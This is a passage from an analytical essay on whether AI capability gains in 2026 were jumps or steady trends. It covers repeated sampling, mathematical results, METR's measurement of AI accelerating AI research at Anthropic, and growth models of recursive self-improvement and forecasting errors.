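On this account, a modest improvement in individual minds crossed a threshold, but its visible effects took many thousands of years to build up. Modern humans existed for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. The example supports the claim that a difference in degree can become a difference in kind, but it is poor evidence that the change will be sudden.

Language models have also had much of this benefit already, because the text they learn from is accumulated human culture. A second such jump would need something they still lack, such as the ability to keep learning as they work and pass the results on. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the advantages people retain. Models in use don't go on learning as people do, and they tend to lose old skills when developers train them on a series of new ones.

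### Can more attempts replace a better model?

Someone who doesn't have the best model can run an older one for longer, run it many times or make several copies work together. If that produces the same results, the better model offers a speed gain. Repeated attempts are the easiest case to calculate. If each attempt has a chance p of success, independent of the others, then

probability of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

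| Chance of success per attempt | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed for an even chance of success | 7 | 69 | 693 | 693 million |

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts can replace one that succeeds half the time if it is feasible to run thousands of attempts and someone can recognise the right answer. This usually isn't possible when the weaker model succeeds only once in a billion attempts. In that case, the better model has an ability that the weaker one lacks for practical purposes, even though they differ only in p, the probability that an attempt succeeds.

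Across a whole test, the gains from repetition shrink because the remaining problems are the hardest. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains that failures on any one problem become exponentially rarer with more attempts, while failures across the test fall only as a power law. If p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the test, the unsolved share after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is half the problems after one attempt, 10% after nine and 1% after 99. If the model has no chance of solving a fifth of the problems, it can't score above 80% with any number of attempts.

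Some of the improvement from reinforcement learning seems to come from models needing fewer attempts at problems they could already solve. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. With many attempts, the original models caught up and often solved more. However, the study used fairly small models, and the *Manufactoria* experiment had the opposite result.

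Human time can also make up for a weaker model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours speeding up a training script with the help of either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speedup. Treating the difference between the models as one of speed assumes that the Opus 4.6 group could have reached the same results with more time. To check this, METR could give people with Opus 4.6 about 14 hours and see whether they matched what the Fable 5 group achieved in eight. If their progress levelled off below that result, the newer model would have added something that more time with Opus 4.6 could not.

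Earlier agents did level off when given more time. Margondai and colleagues cite results from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, on which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. The humans gained much more from extra time, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Models have improved a great deal since then, so humans would probably now need longer to overtake them.

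Adding agents helps when the work divides easily. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 180 configurations. On financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the ones before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. These results fit METR's reason for not counting a thousand one-hour problems as a long task.

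All these methods also need a way to pick out the good results. Suppose a model is right once in a thousand attempts, and an automatic checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Every thousand attempts then produce about one right answer and ten wrong ones that pass the check, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. Running a million attempts doesn't change that percentage. Voting has a similar limit. When a model chooses between two options, the majority of 101 independent attempts is right about 98% of the time if each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance. More computing power can therefore replace a better model far more easily in mathematics and programming than in work where good results are hard to tell from bad ones.

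### A factoring record from existing software

The 2026 record in factoring is a clear speed gain. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into the two primes that produce it. The record for factoring a public RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. It rose to 862 bits on 3 September 2026 and 896 bits on 19 September, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* by PostQuantum.com (2026). Eric Lu of the company Cognition set the 862-bit record with its coding agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic set the 896-bit record with Claude.

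In both cases, the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used idle machines. By the standard formula for the number field sieve, the best known method for numbers of this size, 896 bits take about seven times as much work as 829. The mathematics was already known, and a skilled team with the same hardware could presumably have done the same. A 1,024-bit number would take about thirty times as much work as an 896-bit one. Weis said that keys of this size are now vulnerable to many organisations with large collections of graphics processors, so a gain in speed can still cross a threshold that matters to everyone who uses them.

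### A counterexample that brute force would miss

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches space around a point. If the determinant is never zero, the map doesn't merge nearby points. The conjecture was that another polynomial map can always undo a map with this property, so such a map never merges distant points either.

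In 2026, mathematicians used Anthropic's model Fable to show that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three dimensions, and therefore in all higher ones. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) writes out the counterexample, a polynomial map, in three lines. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same point, so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this with a short calculation. The two-dimensional case was still open when Tao wrote.

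Tao judges it highly unlikely that anyone would find a map like this one by brute force. The polynomials have degree seven, so the determinant could have degree 18, and 1,329 of its coefficients must be zero. Tao compares this with the 120 coefficients available in a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables. Three such polynomials, one for each coordinate, have 360. If each of those could take just three values, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try, too many for any practical increase in speed to make the search feasible.

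However, structure could have guided the search. The formula reuses a few simple pieces, and mathematicians later explained it in geometric terms that make it seem less surprising. A search limited to well-structured maps would be much smaller, but something has to suggest which structure to try. The result is therefore much better evidence of a qualitative change than the factoring record.

How large a change this is depends on whether Fable is compared with humans or with earlier models. The counterexample passes Hutter's slow-motion test, since mathematicians can follow it and have rebuilt it in their own terms, so it does not show a kind of thinking beyond human understanding. The decisive experiment for the comparison with earlier models would be to give one of them the same tools and a thousand times as many attempts. If it also found a counterexample, Fable's advantage would be mostly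 speed. If it never came close, Fable's ability would be new in the sense that matters here.

### Proving that no short calculation exists

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, released in November 2026, are harder to explain as AI merely searching faster. The statement compares how hard it is to compute two quantities from a square table of numbers. To calculate the determinant, one multiplies entries from different rows and columns in every possible way, then adds some of the products and subtracts the others. The permanent is the sum of all the products. For a table of 100 rows, a shortcut computes the determinant with about 333,000 multiplications and divisions, while the standard method for the permanent needs more than 10³¹ multiplications.

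Computer scientists had suspected since the late 1970s that no shortcut exists for computing the permanent. Proving this means ruling out every method that uses only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, including methods nobody has thought of, so testing methods one at a time can never be enough. Before these proofs, the best general lower bound for any explicitly given polynomial dated from 1983 and was only slightly more than proportional to its number of variables. The new theorem shows that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent eventually exceeds every fixed power of the table's size.

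Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on the same day, both with versions that the proof checker Lean can verify. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". Both treated the theorem as what was new, which leaves open whether the reasoning behind it is of a new kind. A proof can solve a famous problem by combining known tools in an order nobody had tried, and a system that tries combinations very quickly would have an advantage there. A new concept that mathematicians went on to use elsewhere would be stronger evidence of a new kind of ability.

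Two companies' models succeeded close together, which suggests that the ability had become fairly common among the strongest systems and that the result was not one model's lucky run. However, the second company may have tried harder once it knew a proof existed.

### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark measures progress in mathematics more systematically than a list of famous problems does. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

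Steady progress could produce this, because by the ECI's formula a score rises slowly at the bottom, quickly in the middle and slowly at the top. If capability rose by the same amount every month, the scores would have been:

| Months after launch | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 4 score | 5% | 12% | 26% | 48% | 70% | 86% | 94% | 97.6% |

The rise was still fast. If Tier 4 had the same slope as the ARC-AGI puzzles, this rise would require a gain of about 33 points on the ECI, which would take more than two years at 14 points a year. It took about half that time, so either Tier 4 separates strong and weak models more sharply than ARC-AGI, or mathematical ability grew about twice as fast as the general index. Rapid rises have happened before. Margondai and colleagues found that models which overtook experts on a test had typically gone from well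 below them to their level or above in one to two years.

Scores alone can't show whether the improvement was in speed or quality, because a developer can also raise them by spending more. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and suspect that benchmark curves can't answer the question. Curves that also showed spending could partly answer it. If an older model with a hundred times the budget per problem matched GPT-6 Astra, the improvement would be a speed gain, but not if the older model's score levelled off at 30%.

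### Work that is hard to check

A computer can check the results of factoring, counterexamples, formal proofs and FrontierMath problems. AI does much worse where success depends on someone's judgment. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents inside AI companies completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to verify. These projects included rewriting existing programs, finding vulnerabilities and making code faster. The agents were significantly weaker when a task required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an adversary.

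METR looked at this more directly in its November update, for which Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgment in AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told reporters he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, though he wanted much more work on the subject.

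The first result is striking because designing a test is similar to work that models do well. A model can write the code for an evaluation in minutes, but it apparently could not tell which evaluation would be worth having. Running a thousand copies would not solve this, because METR's staff would then have to read a thousand designs to find the useful ones.

*TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested whether models could recognise good research without having to produce it. Models read 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and chose the better one in each. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score 60% or more about 4% of the time, and this was the top score among several models, so the evidence that even the best model beat chance is modest. The gap between that model and humans is too large to plausibly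 be due to chance.

In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two models scored near chance and one below it. With only 92 pairs, a fall from 60% to 50% could easily be luck, so the rerun is not good evidence that models got worse at judging research. But the scores also show no sign of the rapid improvement that models made in mathematics over the same months. If research judgment simply followed from general ability, these models should have scored well above the ones tested in August.

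In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, so they are not dismissing the mathematical results. But they argue that these results are weaker evidence about the rest of human work than one might think.

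Chalmers set out a version of the argument for runaway progress that doesn't rely on a general notion of intelligence. It needs only some ability that helps machines create better machines, such as programming. Other abilities then grow rapidly only if they rise along with that one, and he considered it an open question which of them would. He guessed that skill at calculation might correlate well with measured intelligence, and wisdom less well. The results of 2026 look like an early case of that difference.

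### A constant lag or a widening gap

The strongest reply comes from Benjamin Todd (2026), who thinks people confuse being worse at a task with improving slowly at it. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, he estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. One of his examples is LMCA, a collection of more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts and models score each argument, and the researchers compare the scores. Models have improved steadily since 2023, and if that trend continued they would match human experts in the first half of 2028.

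AI has also improved at professional work. On Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Todd argues that some tasks are just harder to check than others, so the usual training methods still work on tasks like these but take longer. He also argues that skills learned on checkable tasks partly carry over to others. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

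His evidence on research taste comes from TasteVal, a benchmark in which models design experiments to improve an outcome, such as how well a trained model does a task, while using as little computing power as possible. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempt by any of 24 experts on each task. This need not contradict the TASTE results, because TasteVal has a measurable goal, so a model can see from each experiment whether it is getting closer. In TASTE, models must judge which proposal is worth pursuing before anyone has results. Models may already be better than people at choosing experiments to reach a given goal but still be poor at choosing the goal.

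Todd's constant lag and the "growing chasm" can also both be right. Suppose a model can manage checkable tasks of 100 hours and open-ended tasks of one hour, and both figures grow tenfold a year, which is close to METR's latest estimate of how fast its time horizon is growing. A year later they are 1,000 hours and 10. The difference has grown from 99 hours to 990, but open-ended work is still two years behind. A lag that lengthened from two years to three would contradict Todd's claim. The LMCA trend points to a steady lag, and the TASTE rerun hints at a longer one. Only repeated tests on a fixed set of judgment tasks, with enough questions to measure small changes, can show which is more typical.

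The gap could also close suddenly. Todd thinks that four more years of existing trends would probably make AI superhuman at many tasks that are difficult to verify, but that researchers might get there much sooner by finding algorithms that learn more efficiently from little feedback. He suspects that finding such an algorithm is a checkable task, because researchers can measure how quickly a model learns, and that it could happen in as little as a year. If so, AI could help find the algorithm, since it is already best at checkable tasks, and then quickly improve at the hard-to-verify tasks it now does worst.

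## Growth models and lab measurements: AI speeding up AI research

The argument from exponential growth to sudden leaps needs a mechanism that raises the growth rate itself. The best candidate is I. J. Good's, in which AI does the research that improves AI. If this feedback is strong enough, progress becomes superexponential even though no single advance stands out as a jump. AI companies already use their own models to write code and run experiments, so the dispute is mainly about how strong the feedback is and how long it can last.

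### The condition for acceleration

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a case in which AI does all AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. Further progress must come from software, which includes a model's design, training method and data. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but researchers find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work.

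Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed set of chips can do. If a new model does the same work with half the computation, A has doubled, and the company can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort per year is therefore proportional to A. Let E be all the research effort so far, and suppose that

A = E^r.

Each doubling of cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. The number r is the return to research, and it is lower if ideas get harder to find more quickly. In percentage terms, A grows r times as fast as E. Since E grows each year by an amount proportional to A, its own growth rate is A/E in suitable units, which gives

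percentage growth rate of A = r × A/E = r × E^(r − 1).

The growth rate rises as effort accumulates if r is above 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative effort more than doubles software efficiency. Growth is exponential if r is exactly 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. The next ones take:

| Return to research (r) | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
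|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |

When r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much effort as the last, so a workforce twice as productive takes twice as long. When r is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much effort, so a workforce twice as productive takes 71% as long. The intervals then add up to 41 months, at which point the formula reaches infinity.

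The model describes growth in the quantity of AI labour and does not include intelligence as a variable. By itself, this growth only speeds up research. It leads to a qualitative change if the extra labour yields ways to build more capable models, which human researchers have found repeatedly.

### Solomonoff's series and the time each cycle takes

An older version of the argument concerns the speed of computers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which Forethought published in August 2026, describes a model from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985). Suppose AI does all the work of improving computers and takes 2 years to double their speed. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that takes six months, and so on:

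2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years.

After n doublings, 4/2^n years remain, and infinitely many doublings fit into the four years.

Now suppose every cycle also includes three months that faster thinking can't shorten, such as time spent making and installing new chips.

| Doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years, no fixed delay | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.004 |
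| Years, with a three-month delay | 2.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.254 |

The first ten doublings now take 6.5 years, and each further ten takes 2.5 years. The total time grows without limit as doublings are added, so speed does not reach infinity on any date. Growth is superexponential at first and then settles into an exponential with one doubling every three months, which is still sixteenfold growth per year.

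*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the *generation time*. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so growth can't reach an infinite value at a finite date, however large the gains are. The same holds if the generation time shrinks toward zero too slowly. For example, if cycles last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so only finitely many finish before any given date.

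Growth can be superexponential even with a fixed generation time, provided the gain per cycle keeps increasing. A system that doubles in its first year, quadruples in its second and grows eightfold in its third is growing superexponentially, but it never becomes infinite in finite time. Hyperbolic growth is therefore only one possible result of strong feedback, and the essay considers it unlikely. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but pretraining a new model takes months and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system and probably run out of improvements if the slower ones don't keep up.

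*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a related limit with a different model. It defines a *reproduction number*, which compares the extra research productivity from a gain with the increase in difficulty that comes with it. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. When research is very fast, the length of the cycle limits how quickly gains can grow. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, gains can multiply by at most 2.25 a year, however much money and computing power the developer adds.

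The feedback could still do harm without further acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring as much progress every year as humans alone would make in a decade.

### How high is the return to software research?

If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. Forethought reviewed evidence on efficiency from several fields. Between 2012 and 2023, the efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Since late 2021, the amount of text a user could process per dollar at a given level of performance had doubled about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought estimated that efficiency doubles about every 6 months for both training and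 running models. It concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than the number of researchers, so r is probably above 1.

That conclusion is not firm. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year. Combining this range with the doubling times gives very different returns:

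| Time for efficiency to double | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Three of the eight combinations fall below 1. The calculation may underestimate the return because it excludes improvements that let models do new things, which Forethought suspects have mattered more than efficiency. But it may overestimate the return if some of the progress attributed to researchers came partly from more chips. The stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, while Forethought's scenario holds it fixed.

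Past returns may not continue. Forethought cites a survey of all kinds of algorithms in which close to half of the algorithm families had almost no gain in efficiency on large problems over several decades.

Thorstad's objection that ideas get harder to find is compatible with a return (r) well above 1. In his semiconductor example, research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5. If chips had been able to do all the research on chips, and nothing else had held them back, progress would have accelerated. Thorstad's other main point, that ability grows much more slowly than computing power, is a stronger objection to the simple model. The model assumes that twice as many AI researchers produce twice as much research, which they may not if they duplicate one another's work or lack an ability that the task requires.

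### Limited computing power for experiments

AI research needs computing power as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs, and the rest on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

Suppose labour and experimental computing power matter equally, so research speed rises with the square root of each. If AI multiplies labour by 100 and the number of chips stays fixed, research goes ten times as fast. The condition for acceleration then becomes r > 2, which only the last row of the table meets.

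Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If every experiment needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many, and the condition returns to r > 1. This argument works when researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size. It works less well for ideas whose benefits appear only in the largest models, because those experiments grow with the models. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well labour can replace experimental computing power was inconclusive.

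AI can also get more research out of a fixed supply of chips by choosing better experiments. In TasteVal, the benchmark on which Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, the model designs the experiments and a fixed coding agent runs them. Jaffe and Sherburn, who published the results in October 2026, reported that models' efficiency on the benchmark had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If a company's own research saw the same 2.3-fold gain, and research speed rises with the square root of computing power, its research would go about 1.5 times as fast, which would ease the shortage of computing power but not end it.

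Work that AI can't improve creates another limit. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each account for half of the cost. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, training becomes 1.8 times cheaper. If AI makes that process a hundred times cheaper, training becomes 1.98 times cheaper, and the gain can never reach 2 while the other process costs the same. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", because progress speeds up and then stalls. A low ceiling on improvement has the same effect, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

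They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with choosing a new architecture. For a year or two, a spurt of progress in the checkable parts of AI research could look like the start of runaway growth. The feedback could also continue but stay narrow, with AI getting ever better at improving algorithms while its broader abilities and the economy speed up much less.

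### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Forethought's model begins once AI has automated all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues derived a condition that also applies while people still do part of the work:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI capability > 1.

Each factor is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. To estimate them, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, treating one extra point as a fixed percentage gain. They drew on earlier studies of training to estimate that roughly 15% more efficiency raises a model's score by one point. They set the return to research at 1, assuming that efficiency and effort both tripled each year. The feedback then sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.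 Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has made research about 9% more productive since the launch of coding agents.

By this estimate, the feedback has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. With a reproduction number of 0.6 in Burtsev's model, an extra gain of 100 would lead to a gain of 60 in the next cycle, then 36, then 22. AI would still speed up research, but people would have to keep adding staff and computing power to maintain the pace.

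The estimate is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues collected figures for growth in algorithmic efficiency at the frontier, which range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. The lowest would raise the threshold from 15% to 18%, and the highest would lower it to about 7%, so the 9% they observed would already be enough. They also think the 9% has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors say they do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

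Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) cites the same model but concludes that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 9% and 15% imply only 1.7 times. Such a large difference between two readings of one model shows how little the available data constrain it.

Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may therefore be needed just to keep progress from slowing. If he is right, AI could do more and more of the research without progress speeding up. In September he saw no sign of runaway acceleration, but he acknowledged that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

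### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the most direct measurement less than six weeks later. A small team spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, examining AI research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on staffing, training computation and the performance of released and unreleased models. The team did not test the unreleased models.

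Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's internal capability index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks varies give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic had also made relatively slow progress before late 2025, which may make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

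When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

AI's share of the speed-up is harder to establish. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as a cause. It thought other factors besides AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. If the causes add together, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Anthropic's employees disagreed about AI's share, and one named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

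In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In an earlier review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) had found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because people find it hard to judge such effects accurately. The amount of code per engineer per day rose eightfold, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

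A large increase in individual productivity could still produce only a doubling of overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from the doubling. Progress comes partly from growth in training computation, so if AI caused the doubling, software must have been improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally, that requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times as much labour.

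Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, but her figure does not show that it will. Anthropic's index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, and a tenfold gain in labour spread over 29 points is about 8% per point. That is close to Cunningham and colleagues' estimate and below their 15% threshold. However, Anthropic's index is not the public one, and the 15% threshold is uncertain.

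Outsiders can't check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions. The company told METR these were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. In the private version, the central estimate was just below double, and Anthropic called a higher figure plausible. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at double the pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

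### Telling a feedback loop from a temporary boost

Rapid progress alone doesn't show that the feedback sustains itself. As Burtsev points out, a company can move quickly by spending heavily even if its reproduction number is below 1, and a company whose number has just passed 1 may at first seem to speed up only a little. METR's estimate of a doubled pace fits either case.

How the pace changes next would be more informative. If the boost was a one-off, Anthropic's index should keep rising by about 29 points a year or slow down as the easy gains run out, whereas self-sustaining feedback should push the rate higher, perhaps to 40 points a year and then 55. At 40 points a year, the index would gain 20 points in six months instead of 14.5, a large enough difference to detect if the scores are about as precise as those of the public index.

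A rising pace could still come from extra staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue without growth in outside inputs. If a company kept speeding up for a year while its staff and computing power barely grew, that would be strong evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. Companies rarely stop growing, so researchers will usually have to estimate how much each input contributes, which requires spending data that AI companies have mostly not published.

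Comparing the overall pace of progress with how much AI helps researchers would also be useful. If AI makes researchers 10 times as productive one year and 20 times the next, but the pace of progress stays at twice the old rate, harder problems are offsetting the gains. To measure how much AI helps, a company could randomly assign older and newer models to research teams and compare how much each team achieved. If each extra index point added 20% to research output instead of 9%, the case for self-sustaining feedback would be much stronger.

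*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If the time from one model to the next fell from six months to three and then to six weeks, Solomonoff's argument would describe the trend well while the halving continued. If the time stopped falling at three months, growth could be very fast but could not become infinite in finite time.

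Measurements at a single company could miss feedback between companies. Suppose a gain of 1 at either of two companies leads to a further gain of 0.7 at that company in the next cycle and, because the companies copy each other's methods, a gain of 0.4 at the other. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but if both start with a gain of 1, each gains 1.1 (0.7 + 0.4) in the next cycle.

Even a good measurement would apply only to the period it covered. The return to research could fall from 1.2 this year to 0.8 the next if researchers used up the improvements that AI finds easily. A new method could then raise it again.

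## Forecasts: what experts' errors show

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, observe that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. The size of a surprise depends on the forecast as much as on the event, so a long run of surprises can look like a run of leaps even if progress was steady.

### How a steady trend keeps surprising people

Suppose a measure doubles every year, and a forecaster always expects the next year's gain to equal the last one.

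| Year | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast made a year earlier | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Actual value | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

The forecast is 25% too low every year, although the measure never leaves its trend. Someone who extended the exponential instead would make no errors. They would be wrong once if the level jumped, and every year after a change of slope until they revised the growth rate. An error is therefore evidence of a break only if the forecast followed the trend, and it takes several errors to tell a jump from a faster trend.

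Overconfidence produces surprises too. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) describes asking people for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On a question about how AI would rank in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so scattered that at most half could be right, whatever the outcome. He found the same overconfidence on every question, so even ordinary progress would surprise many of these people.

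### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (24 October 2026), Todd compared forecasts from several groups with the previous 18 months of AI progress. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within 6 months usually took 6 to 18 months.

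Todd includes his own errors. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gives two reasons for underestimating progress. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. Neither mistake implies that AI jumped in 2026, because the first was doubting a speed-up that had already happened and the second was thinking in linear terms.

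The misses are also less independent than they look, because a single speed-up would push benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue above expectations together. A dozen low forecasts might all reflect one change. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) shows how far a forecast can lag behind the data. Its survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about METR's time horizon at 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, the rate METR first estimated for 2019 to 2025. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anthropic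 had announced the model before the survey began, so part of the surprise came from the delay in measuring it.

The experts' longer-range forecast was slower still, with a median date of 2030 for an 8-hour horizon. Doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027, so a forecaster who expects that much of a slowdown will be surprised even if the trend only continues.

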